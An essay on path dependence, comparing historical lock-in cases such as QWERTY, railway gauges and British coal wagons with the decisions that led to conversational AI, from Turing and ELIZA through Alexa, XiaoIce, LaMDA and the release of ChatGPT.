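Many engineers would choose a broader railway gauge if they were starting again, but don't think the gain would justify converting. The larger cost arises where different gauges meet. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s and standardised fairly quickly through mergers and agreements between companies once long-distance traffic grew. Spain has not standardised, because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

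Puffert blames the inefficiency on a lack of foresight, since people who built lines for local traffic couldn't know that those lines would later join up. The railways are stronger evidence for path dependence than QWERTY is, but they give little support to the claim that markets pass up obvious improvements.

### Coal wagons

Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways carried coal in very small wagons. In 1915 the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages". They stayed small because the track, the terminals and the equipment for handling freight had all been built to fit them.

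The economist Van Vleck defended Britain's small coal wagons in the 1990s, arguing that they let a merchant take a little coal at a time and saved the expense of carting small loads by road from a larger wagon. Scott (2001), in *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"*, examined the costs of the system and why attempts to modernise it failed. Puffert reports that Scott found few coal users benefited from small deliveries. Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the money spent.

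Railways didn't earn that return, because collieries and other businesses owned many of the wagons. By law, the railways had to either carry even antiquated wagons at fixed rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. Most of the savings would also have come only after a large share of the old wagons had gone, so a railway that replaced a tenth of them would have paid a tenth of the cost for much less than a tenth of the benefit.

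The system did not arise by accident, because in the mid-nineteenth century it suited both the collieries and the railways for collieries to own wagons, and the law protected the owners from being exploited by the railways. The arrangement long outlasted those conditions. A solution came soon after the government nationalised the railways and the mines following the Second World War.

Van Vleck's lower estimate of the savings assumed that ownership and rules would not change. Scott let them change, but Puffert concedes that he didn't estimate the cost of changing them, so it is unclear whether the old wagons were a remediable mistake. That cost would be very hard to estimate, because Britain nationalised two industries for reasons that went far beyond wagons.

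Even so, this is the best evidence that a costly design can persist for decades while people know about the problem. The people who could see the solution lacked either the power or the incentive to carry it out. This is also a reason for caution in applying the case to chatbots, because a company that owns a chatbot can change its design without the agreement of thousands of separate owners.

### Reactors and pesticides

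Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant. Puffert summarises the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 argument about how this design came to dominate. Engineers had developed it for submarines. During the Cold War, governments rushed it into use because they cared more about quickly demonstrating a peaceful use of nuclear power than about finding the most efficient reactor. Engineers then learned more with each reactor they built, which made light water the sensible choice for the next one.

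This closely resembles Arthur's example in which technology A starts ahead and nobody tries B for long enough to improve it. Cowan gave scientific and engineering reasons to think that other designs might have become better with the same amount of development, but the evidence doesn't establish that they would have. Scott could estimate the savings from larger wagons, whereas Cowan had to judge what a reactor would have been like after decades of work that nobody did.

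The case is also weak evidence that free markets fail, because states created the early lead. A sponsor with enough money can give a design its start for reasons that have little to do with its eventual users. Engineers' experience can then keep the design ahead after the political urgency has passed, even if the sponsor is no longer in charge.

Cowan and Gunby later studied lock-in on a much smaller scale, among farmers. Some farmers control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field can kill the predators. A farmer surrounded by sprayers therefore has to spray too, and a district may stay with chemicals because nobody can persuade every farm to stop together. New pests, or pests that resist the chemicals, have sometimes ended this lock-in. Lock-in of this kind can differ between districts, and it can end when conditions change.

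### Sixty rounds in a laboratory

Historical cases of lock-in are few, and people argue over each one. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in in an experiment by having volunteers choose between competing platforms, one of which was inferior. *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect* (Klein 2009) quotes their summary that in 60 rounds of competition the volunteers "never got stuck on the inferior platform", even when it had a substantial head start.

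Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of lock-in lay "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Their result counts against the idea that a head start is enough by itself to cause lock-in, and is good evidence that people can coordinate on a better option when they have a reasonable chance to discover that it is better.

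The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Sixty rounds are enough to rule out frequent lock-in but not occasional lock-in. If each round independently had a one-in-twenty chance of going wrong, all sixty would still go well about 5% of the time. That failure rate would matter a great deal for standards that whole economies use for a century.

A laboratory also leaves out much of what kept people from switching in the real cases. Volunteers don't spend a hundred hours learning a platform or own wagons that switching would make worthless. The experimenters could call one platform inferior because they had set the payoffs, but in Cowan's account of reactors, nobody could know the payoffs of the alternatives without spending years developing them. The experiment therefore tests the kind of lock-in that Liebowitz and Margolis most often dispute, a known and avoidable mistake, much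 better than it tests Puffert's cases, in which people choose before they can know which option is better.

### Judging a new case

The cases come apart when the same three questions go to each of them.

| Case | Was the origin accidental? | What feedback, and when? | Was the rejected option better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | No, but the reason for it soon passed | Typists and offices, from the late 1880s | Slightly, at most |
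| VHS | No, it came from company strategy | Manufacturers and distributors from 1977, rental shops from about 1982 | Probably not |
| Railway gauge | Largely | Connecting lines, from the 1830s | Somewhat |
| Coal wagons | No | Shared equipment and divided ownership, by the early 1900s | Yes, by a wide margin |
| Light-water reactors | Partly, through political urgency | Engineers' experience, after the first power stations | Possibly |

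None of the five cases clearly combines an accidental origin with a large, avoidable loss, the combination that made QWERTY famous. The accidental origin appears in the gauge case and the loss in the wagon case. Anyone who argues that chatbots arose by accident and caused a large, avoidable loss is claiming a combination that the best historical cases don't show.

Proving that the rejected option was better requires a fair test, preferably run by someone with no stake in the result. Dvorak tested his own keyboard. The researchers who found that people edit faster with DirectGPT, or prefer generated web pages to chat replies, had also built those systems. They signed their work and described their methods, so their evidence is stronger than the Navy's anonymous report. But an independent team should repeat the experiments before anyone concludes that chat locked out a better option, a claim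 that was never proven for the Dvorak keyboard.

The test must also specify a date, because how well a design suits a technology can change as the technology does. QWERTY was an excellent layout for the typewriters of 1873 but a poor one for those of 1900. Conversation could likewise have suited the language models of 2022 better than it suits today's.

Feedback can also explain an outcome only if it began first. The rental shops Arthur described were real, but they arrived after VHS had taken the lead. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots, because the most visible feedback, the habits of hundreds of millions of users, began only after ChatGPT came out. Those habits may explain why later products also had a chat window, but not why OpenAI chose dialogue in 2022 or why Google had built Meena two years earlier. If feedback helped to produce those decisions, it must have operated among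 researchers, investors or companies.

The appeal of a good story is another problem. Liebowitz and Margolis complained in Reason that the keyboard story was "charming" and easy to tell, and that writers kept using it for years after its main evidence had been discredited. One appealing detail is that all the letters of "typewriter" are in the top row of a QWERTY keyboard, which David wrote let Remington's salesmen tap out the name quickly to impress customers. Kay calculated in 2011 that the odds of all those letters ending up in the top row by chance were about one in 5,000.

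But the calculation rules out only chance. In Sholes's ring of typebars, the letters of the top row alternated with the numbers, which kept them apart from other letters. Common letters such as E, T, R and I most needed separating, and they make up much of the word "typewriter". Most of the pattern could therefore have had a mechanical cause. By 2025 Galbraith and Kay thought the salesmen's story unlikely.

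The famous examples also overstate how common lock-in is, because writers tend to notice standards that look odd and have lasted. Liebowitz and Margolis could easily list technologies that gave way to better ones, as typewriters did to computers and DOS did to Windows, but such cases rarely become famous. This selection bias also helps the critics, because refuting the most famous example can look like refuting the theory, while the coal wagons get far less attention.

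A better method is to list the decisions first and then ask which mattered. For AI, the list has to include decisions that changed nothing and products that disappeared, as well as the release of ChatGPT.

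## Which decisions were open before 2020

After ChatGPT, most people came to know AI as a general-purpose program that they talk to and that calls itself "I". An earlier decision mattered to this outcome only if the people making it seriously considered an available alternative, and choosing that alternative would have changed the outcome permanently. Histories of the chatbot often begin with Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper made typed conversation the test of an intelligent machine. His decision is the obvious candidate if a single early one led to this outcome.

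### Turing's second choice

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions two hidden players and tries to work out which is which. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) describes how Turing began with a man pretending to be a woman and then replaced the man with a machine. The machine does well if the interrogator is wrong as often as with the man.

Before Turing chose conversation for his game, he introduced a version in 1948 that used chess, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025). *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) finds that he was content with chess until the second half of 1949. Then the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi objected that chess proves little because it follows fixed rules, and they wanted to see a machine master language. Turing switched to language because a thought experiment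 persuades opponents only if they accept its terms.

Turing therefore had another option, chess, and had already used it. But sticking with chess in 1950 would probably have changed little, because AI researchers spent decades on it anyway. According to the Computer History Museum, many of them thought it the ideal model of intelligent problem-solving. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of the field, never planned to hold a Turing test. Turing's paper gave them a definition of their task, which was to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. In an earlier article, *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Gonçalves argues that this definition still drives AI research. If so, Turing influenced the field's goal, but a chess program fits the definition as well as a chatbot does.

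Turing's paper had a more direct effect on people who wrote chatbots. In 1991 the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner started an annual contest for programs that could pass as human, and a program called PC Therapist won the first three. Minsky urged Loebner in 1995 to "revoke his stupid prize". The entrants mostly relied on prepared tricks, which Turing had ruled out. He wanted a machine that learned, and in 1951 he said arranging its lessons to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating".

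*State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* reports that researchers still tend to model their human evaluations of chatbots on the Turing test. The test therefore affects how they score a chatbot once they have decided to build one. It doesn't explain why OpenAI built ChatGPT, which was very bad at passing for human because it kept reminding people that it was a language model.

### ELIZA and its therapist

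Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. The program matched patterns, as he explained in *ELIZA* (1966). It searched each message for keywords, which a script ranked by importance. Each keyword had templates for cutting the sentence into pieces, and each template had rules for building a reply from them. One template matched "I am" followed by any words, and its rule put "How long have you been" in front of those words. The program also swapped words such as "my" and "your".

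Suppose a student types, "I am nervous about my exams." ELIZA asks how long she has been nervous about her exams. She answers, "My sister passed hers, so everyone compares us." ELIZA finds "my", discards everything after the comma, matches "sister" to a rule about relatives and asks to hear more about her family. If she then types only "Typical", which matches no keyword, ELIZA can use a stock phrase, such as "please go on", or return to an earlier statement and ask whether this has anything to do with her sister passing her exams.

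Weizenbaum gave his program the role of a therapist because a therapist can seem to know "almost nothing of the real world" without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum chose the role to hide the program's lack of knowledge, not to create an emotional bond.

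Weizenbaum could have picked a role other than the therapist, because ELIZA's script was separate from the program. Colleagues at MIT soon tried ELIZA in teaching. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum didn't mean to invent a chatbot. He meant ELIZA to be a platform for studying how people interpret what a computer tells them, Shrager argues, and the therapist was only a demonstration. Shrager cites the title of the 1966 paper, the experiments it proposed, and a signed outline for a second paper found in Weizenbaum's archive. The case is good but not conclusive. The writer Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed Weizenbaum, described ELIZA as a simulation or caricature of a therapist.

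Weizenbaum lost control of the program. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby company, wrote a copy in Lisp, which was becoming the standard language of AI research. Cosell's copy spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while the original went unseen for about 50 years. In 1977 a magazine printed a BASIC version only a couple of pages long. Three popular home computers came out the same year, and their owners typed it in. These events resemble the small events that path-dependence theorists look for, since timing and a choice of programming language helped make the therapist famous.

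Weizenbaum warned in 1966 that people trusted computer output too readily, writing that "a certain danger lurks there". IEEE Spectrum reports that ELIZA also made him question Turing's idea, because the program could hold a convincing conversation without understanding any of it. His 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, shocked the industry. Roach quotes its argument that computers leave no room for the imagination behind "authentic human judgment".

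If Weizenbaum had chosen a different script for ELIZA, someone else would probably have built a chatbot therapist. Slater (2022) points out in *Chatbots* that Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had moved into computer science, was publishing on simulated neurosis before ELIZA appeared. In 1966 Colby and two colleagues described a computer method of psychotherapy, and he later created PARRY, a program that imitated a patient. Language models are also not technical descendants of ELIZA, as they don't follow a written script.

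### Sliders, agents and a paperclip

By the 1990s most people used computers by pointing at things on a screen. At two conferences in 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of MIT debated whether that should continue.

Shneiderman, who coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982, wanted much more of it. In the transcript, *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), he demonstrated FilmFinder, which showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity. Users dragged sliders to remove films that were too long or of the wrong type, and titles appeared once fewer than 25 were left. He also showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders that contained odd yellow lines. His team suspected a bug, but the lines were drug arrests from a single day in one county. He doubted that anyone could program an agent in advance to look for such patterns.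 He also thought that people take responsibility for a result only if they feel in control of how they got it.

Maes replied that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, and that most new users had no training. People with too much to do delegate, and she expected them to delegate to software. One of her group's agents sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, to go no lower than $9 and to hold out for most of two months. She accepted that delegating meant giving up some control, as she did with a car mechanic.

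In 1997, Maes and Shneiderman, two leading designers with opposite instincts, each had a workable idea for the future of software in which conversation played little part. Maes said that most agents had no human character and didn't use natural language. Shneiderman noted that several commercial products that let people question a database or spreadsheet in English had disappeared. Both doubted that speech would be useful except in special cases, such as when people's hands are busy. By the end of their debate, they largely agreed on combining an agent that works out of sight with a good visual interface.

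Microsoft, by contrast, gave Office 97 an animated paperclip called Clippy. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office, recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that his team wanted to imitate the colleague everybody in an office asks for help. The computers in *Star Trek* were another model. Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, who had run the experiments on social responses to computers, advised the team, so in this case at least, academic research led directly to a product with a persona.

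Microsoft had two alternatives of its own. Office 95 already included the Answer Wizard, which took questions in ordinary language and had no on-screen character. The other alternative came from Eric Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research. *Lumiere Project* describes a system that estimated how likely a user was to want help. It opened a small window only when the estimate passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a "volume control" for interruptions. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed.

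The Office team used simpler rules to decide when to interrupt. If someone typed "Dear", a name and a new line, Clippy offered to help with the letter. Horvitz had worried that such tips would distract people. Sinofsky thinks the letter prompt was the great mistake, but also that the more sophisticated method wasn't good enough for a program with so many commands. Both men were defending their own work, and Office 97 didn't include Horvitz's way of handling interruptions, so it is hard to say who was right.

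Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, had mocked Clippy as "the clown" throughout its development, so the company had considered doing without it. In April 2001, according to Tom's Hardware, Microsoft announced that it would switch Clippy off by default. If Microsoft had left Clippy out in 1997, Office would only have reached the same result sooner. Clippy's failure also didn't put companies off personas for long. Apple launched Siri in 2011, and Microsoft followed with Cortana.

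### The head start that went nowhere

Siri arrived in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014. Both came from wealthy companies, answered to a name and spoke in the first person. Hundreds of millions of people got used to Alexa, but they used it for weather updates, reminders, timers and music, according to Fortune (2024).

Amazon had hoped that owners of its Echo speakers would shop by voice, but few did. The *Wall Street Journal* estimated that Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021 (Thurrott, *Amazon Reportedly Lost Over $25 Billion on its Devices Business*). The estimate also covers Kindles, television sticks and video doorbells, so it doesn't show how much Alexa lost by itself. One former senior employee told the *Journal* that staff had worried they had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer". In mid-November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released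 ChatGPT, Fortune (2022) relayed a report that Amazon was about to lay off roughly 10,000 people, with the devices division affected most.

Text bots had a shorter boom. When Facebook opened Messenger to them in April 2016, one headline suggested that this might be the most important launch since Apple's App Store, according to The Ringer's *The Chatbot Revolution Is on Hold* (2017). A Fortune columnist (2016) predicted a backlash within days, complaining that a weather bot couldn't tell where she was even after she sent it a map pin.

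The backlash came in less than a year. Facebook's bots could handle only 30% of requests without human help, according to Digiday's *Drop it like it's bot*. The fashion retailer Everlane, one of the first companies to use Messenger for customer service, went back to email. Facebook then scaled back its emphasis on AI, and the headline of The Register's *Confirmed* (2017) joked that the bots had started working "like a miracle". Businesses clearly had other options in this period and used them.

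Conversation had an early lead, with famous brands, billions of dollars and a speaker in millions of kitchens, but it did not become the main way of using computers before 2020. Simple lock-in does not easily explain this. In Arthur's model, a lead grows only with increasing returns, and later Echo buyers gained very little from earlier ones because the speaker still did the same few jobs. People kept using screens for everything else.

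The companies with the lead didn't benefit from it later, either. OpenAI had never sold a voice assistant, while Amazon demonstrated an Alexa built on a large language model and then struggled to release it. Ars Technica's *Alexa's survival hinges on you buying more expensive Amazon devices* (2025) describes the eventual product, Alexa+, as Amazon's attempt to finally make the assistant profitable. The chatbots of 2022 seem to have influenced Alexa more than Alexa influenced them.

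Lock-in remains possible if feedback couldn't begin while bots still understood so little. Setting a timer takes one command, so Alexa may never have been a test of whether people would stick with real dialogue. But in that case, the ability of the models mattered more than the head start, and any lock-in to chatbots must have begun around 2022 or later.

### XiaoIce

Microsoft had more success in China with XiaoIce, a companion chatbot it launched there in May 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) write that the primary goal was for users to form "long-term, emotional connections" with it. They report that it attracted more than 660 million users in five countries, though they count everyone who subscribed.

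To design the persona, the team collected the conversations of millions of people, excluded those who swore, bullied or made inappropriate requests, and found that most of the remaining users were young women. For the messaging app WeChat, it therefore made XiaoIce an 18-year-old girl who was reliable, sympathetic, affectionate and funny. In one sample conversation, a user remarks that XiaoIce always replies within seconds, and it answers that it would do anything for him.

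XiaoIce's team measured success by conversation turns per session, the average number of exchanges before a user stops. XiaoIce averaged 23 across its users, which Zhou and colleagues say is higher than the averages for other chatbots and even for conversations between humans.

This measure scores a program that books a concert ticket in two turns lower than one that takes ten, even though a busy person would prefer the faster one. Zhou and colleagues saw this problem, and they also knew that a bot could stretch a conversation by repeatedly asking what the user meant. They averaged the measure over one to six months, reasoning that people would abandon a bot that wasted their time and return to a useful one. That removes some of the perverse incentive, but a longer conversation still counts as better.

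*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (Shum, He and Li, 2018) reports that the longest single session in China ran to 7,151 turns over 29 hours and 33 minutes, or about one turn every 15 seconds. The paper presents such sessions as a sign of XiaoIce's value in people's daily lives, but this one could equally be a sign that the user found it hard to stop.

Microsoft built XiaoIce and Cortana at about the same time, but designed only XiaoIce for emotional connection. Zhou and colleagues contrast XiaoIce with Cortana, Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, which were built for getting things done. Affective design was therefore a separate decision from making a system conversational.

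Affective design also has a separate history in research. Researchers largely studied computers and emotions separately until the mid-1990s, as Tuschling and Weber-Guskar explain in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*. Then Rosalind Picard at MIT coined the term "affective computing" for work on machines that detect, respond to or influence emotions. Much of this work used facial expressions, heart rate and the skin's electrical resistance, and didn't need conversation.

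Slater traces XiaoIce's count of turns per session back to the simulated therapy of the 1960s. XiaoIce's developers did name ELIZA and PARRY as forerunners. But Slater also says that Colby wanted to understand irrational belief and had no interest in attracting traffic or customers, so XiaoIce's developers used the form of the early chatbots for a new purpose.

XiaoIce is good evidence that an emotional chatbot could attract a very large audience without a large language model. It is weaker evidence about the general-purpose assistants of 2022, because Microsoft's attempt to repeat the success in English went badly. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down 16 hours later, after users had taught it to post abuse. If XiaoIce and Tay influenced ChatGPT at all, they may have done so by showing developers what could go wrong.

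### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, published an essay in 2020 called *The Hardware Lottery*. She used the phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the time, not because it is better than the alternatives.

For decades, most AI researchers passed over neural networks in favour of symbolic programs, which apply rules of logic, or simpler statistical methods. Meanwhile, companies were developing graphics chips for computer games. These chips do many small calculations at once, which also suits neural networks. Symbolic programs gain much less from them, because each step often depends on the result of the one before. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on a home computer with graphics chips. It easily beat its symbolic and statistical rivals at recognising what was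 in photographs, and much of the field switched to neural networks.

Developing chips for games wasn't an open decision about AI, because the companies that made them weren't choosing between approaches to AI. It better fits David's idea of path dependence, since people made sensible decisions about games without weighing their effects on language AI. Without games, the change might still have come, but later. Search engines and online advertising were already making machine learning very profitable, and the companies behind them could eventually have paid for their own chips.

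Graphics chips made large language models practical much sooner, but they didn't favour chat in particular, because they do the same kind of arithmetic whether the network is finishing a line of code, filling in a template or answering a question. Cheap computing may still have helped conversation more than other designs, because open-ended conversation, unlike a menu, hardly works without a language model, as the bots of 2016 had shown. That helps explain why chat became possible, but not why companies preferred it to other products that use the same models.

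### Influence and resemblance

For nearly every decision before 2020, another option was available and somebody had seriously considered it. In most cases, though, taking that option would not have changed the outcome.

| Decision or event | Alternative, and who favoured it | Would the alternative have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation as the test of intelligence, 1950 | Chess, which Turing had used in 1948 | Probably not |
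| ELIZA as a therapist, 1966 | Other scripts, and experiments that Weizenbaum planned | Probably not, since Colby was doing similar work |
| Direct manipulation as the normal interface, 1990s | Delegating tasks to software agents, as Maes proposed | Unclear, but her agents weren't chatbots |
| Clippy, 1997 | Help without a character, or Horvitz's quieter interruptions | No, Microsoft dropped the character anyway |
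| Voice assistants and bots, 2011–2016 | Screens, menus and email, which most users and some retailers preferred | No, those stayed dominant anyway |
| XiaoIce as a companion, 2014 | A task assistant, which Microsoft also built | Probably not, outside companion products |
| Graphics chips for neural networks, by 2012 | Symbolic and statistical methods, which most researchers had preferred | Yes for the date of language models, no for the chat format |

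To show that an early choice influenced the systems of 2022, a historian needs something that passed from one to the other, such as a component, a researcher or a stated reason. Graphics chips clearly meet this standard, because companies trained language models on later versions of them. Turing's influence can also be traced, through the definition of AI that McCarthy and Minsky took from him and through the way researchers evaluate dialogue, but it is much weaker. The reasons OpenAI gave for choosing dialogue were practical.

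The other cases mainly resemble what came later. People can hand the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 a job and go away, as Maes wanted, but developers arrived at these agents by training language models. People who confide in ChatGPT behave much like Weizenbaum's secretary. If people tend to respond socially to anything that talks to them, that tendency would produce both behaviors even if ChatGPT inherited nothing from ELIZA.

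The early chatbots could have had more influence than this through one indirect route, the web text used to train language models. That text includes accounts of ELIZA, discussions of the Turing test and a great deal of fiction about talking computers. It may affect the character that a base model produces when a developer prompts it to play an assistant. The effect would be very hard to measure, because a fair comparison would need a second large model trained on text that never mentioned a talking machine.

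## Which decisions were open between 2020 and early 2023

The decisions made from 2020 onwards are easier to trace. Only a few companies could train a large language model, and many of the people who decided what to do with one have since given interviews or testified in court. But most of them spoke after ChatGPT had succeeded, and they disagree about some basic facts.

### GPT-3 for programmers

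OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. A customer's software sent some text to OpenAI's computers and received a continuation.

OpenAI had hardly any experience of selling products. An engineering manager who joined that October recalls in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that its product group was "brand new". Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said that when OpenAI developed its GPT models, there was no sense that it could make a business of them (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*).

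A chatbot for the general public was technically possible in 2020, since GPT-3 could play an assistant when given a sample conversation. But nobody at OpenAI is on record as proposing one that year, so the decision fails the second question in the test for open decisions, whether the people deciding seriously considered the alternative. The decision still had an indirect effect, because people trying the models on OpenAI's test page wrote most of the prompts the company later used to train InstructGPT.

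### Google's unreleased chatbots

People at Google, by contrast, argued for years about whether to release a chatbot. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started Meena as a side project in about 2018. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, from March 2023, reports that his team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders refused because Meena didn't meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

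Noam Shazeer, who had helped to invent the transformer, joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives wouldn't allow a public demonstration. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asked the two men to stay but didn't promise to release the chatbot. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI. Its product, which opened to the public in September 2022, lets people talk to chatbots that play characters such as Socrates or a psychologist.

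Google may have come close to releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, says the company considered launching it at its annual conference, then dropped the idea when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy among staff. Google fired him that year and says his concerns had no merit, so his word alone is weak evidence of why it dropped the idea. In August 2022, the company let the public try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, but users could only follow a set of structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

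Google had more to lose than a start-up did, because an offensive chatbot could have damaged trust in its search engine, which earned most of its money. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, gave another reason in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer*. He said the company had judged chatbots as it would judge a search engine, which ought to be right every time, and by that standard they weren't nearly good enough. Google hadn't quite appreciated how useful they could be for tasks people don't use a search engine for, such as writing a note to a vet. Yet Dean recalled that many Google employees had enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic.

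Google's leaders had a working chatbot and repeatedly considered releasing it, so the decision was open. If they had released it in 2020 or 2021, the public would probably have encountered such systems sooner, and Google could have taken the lead. People might also have formed a different idea of what a chatbot was for, since De Freitas wanted Meena to be good at conversation rather than office work.

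This difference is less likely to have lasted, because OpenAI and Anthropic were already working on assistants that did tasks. An early release could also have gone wrong. Tay had embarrassed Microsoft within a day of its release in 2016, and some Google employees were thinking of it when they worried about Meena. A similar failure in 2020 might have made every large company more cautious.

Google's refusal to release its chatbot did not keep the idea off the market, because the people who had built it could leave and build another. Shazeer later said that he and De Freitas had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

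### Following instructions without a chat window

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on contractors' answers and rankings, and let customers try test versions for more than a year before making it its default model in January 2022. When Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a prompt written to make it follow instructions.

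OpenAI could have left customers to write elaborate prompts, but training on human feedback improved the models so much that other developers would probably have adopted it even if OpenAI had not. Google's DeepMind used it for its chatbot Sparrow, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But Sparrow came out after OpenAI's InstructGPT, so DeepMind may have learned from OpenAI's results.

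In the OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside ChatGPT, AI assistants, and building at OpenAI* (2025), Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI in 2022, says that GPT-3.5 had been available for months before ChatGPT and that the two looked the same on the company's tests. He says OpenAI had "just put the interface in" and reduced the need for careful prompts. If he is right, a language model that had attracted little public notice became famous once it had a chat window.

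ChatGPT differed from the earlier models in more than its chat window. It was free and anyone could use it, while the earlier models were mainly for developers who paid. The training also differed. In its announcement, OpenAI showed how InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered a request about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI picked that example, so it doesn't show how often the answers differed, but it does mean that the interface can't explain all of ChatGPT's popularity. The company could have put InstructGPT on a free public page at any time in 2022, with one box for a request and no conversation, though nobody knows how popular that would have been.

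### The Claude that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. *Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published in March 2023, states that the company decided to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to customers once the model's lead over publicly available AI had narrowed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic had delayed Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was and didn't want to start a race. In February 2026 he called the delay "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). NDTV dates the public release to March 2023, so a six-month delay would have begun around September 2022. Amodei is presumably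 counting from when Claude was ready for customers, not from when Anthropic first trained it.

All these accounts come from Anthropic and reflect well on it. But Anthropic said in March 2023 that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI, so Amodei didn't invent the worry about a race years later.

Anthropic could therefore have released Claude in the autumn of 2022. That would have brought the first popular chatbot forward by perhaps two or three months and might have made Anthropic the best-known AI company. People would still have used much the same kind of product, because Claude was also a conversational assistant.

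### Meta's two attempts

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online for people in the United States. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, later said that people had found it boring because Meta had made it safe.

In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists. Users could ask it to do things such as summarise research or write an encyclopedia article. It invented research that sounded plausible, and Meta took the public version down after three days. Meta could have kept it online with stronger warnings, but that would probably have changed little because Galactica was a tool for one profession.

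The public could talk to BlenderBot 3 nearly four months before ChatGPT, but being first wasn't enough to make other companies hurry. Galactica's failure is evidence against the idea that a specialised tool would have been the safe choice in 2022. Scientists need accurate summaries, which language models were poor at producing. A general chatbot could make just as many mistakes and still be useful for writing a birthday poem or a polite email.

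### How OpenAI arrived at ChatGPT

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a system from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers. According to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's team liked WebGPT's conversational interface and began adding a similar one to GPT-3.5.

The team also had a technical motive, described in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI wanted to improve its models by training them on human feedback, and the team expected dialogue to provide a steady supply of corrections because people in a conversation keep reacting to what the model has written. If so, conversation was a way to train the model before it was a product. OpenAI gave a different reason in its announcement, that dialogue lets people ask follow-up questions, but both could be true.

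The first outside testers weren't enthusiastic. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Kahn that the testers didn't know what they were supposed to talk about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. It had also demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's developer conference that year, to almost no reaction. When the team later gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, only about 10% used it every day, as one researcher remembers it. Two people who ran their own companies, however, used it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

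Staff also discussed releasing a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding. John Schulman, another founder, argued for keeping the product general. These discussions are the best evidence that OpenAI might have released something else, but they aren't good evidence that it considered giving up conversation. The expert systems Brockman described were still chatbots, and a tool for writing or meetings could easily have been one too.

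OpenAI could also have waited. GPT-4 was already in development, and some staff wanted to launch with that or at least with something more polished, especially after watching other companies' bots fail. Others worried that a competitor would launch first. With two weeks left in November, Schulman decided to go ahead, according to two colleagues who spoke to The Verge. The company was still unsure the night before the launch. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions and thought only about five of the answers were acceptable, as his colleague Mark Chen recalls on the OpenAI Podcast.

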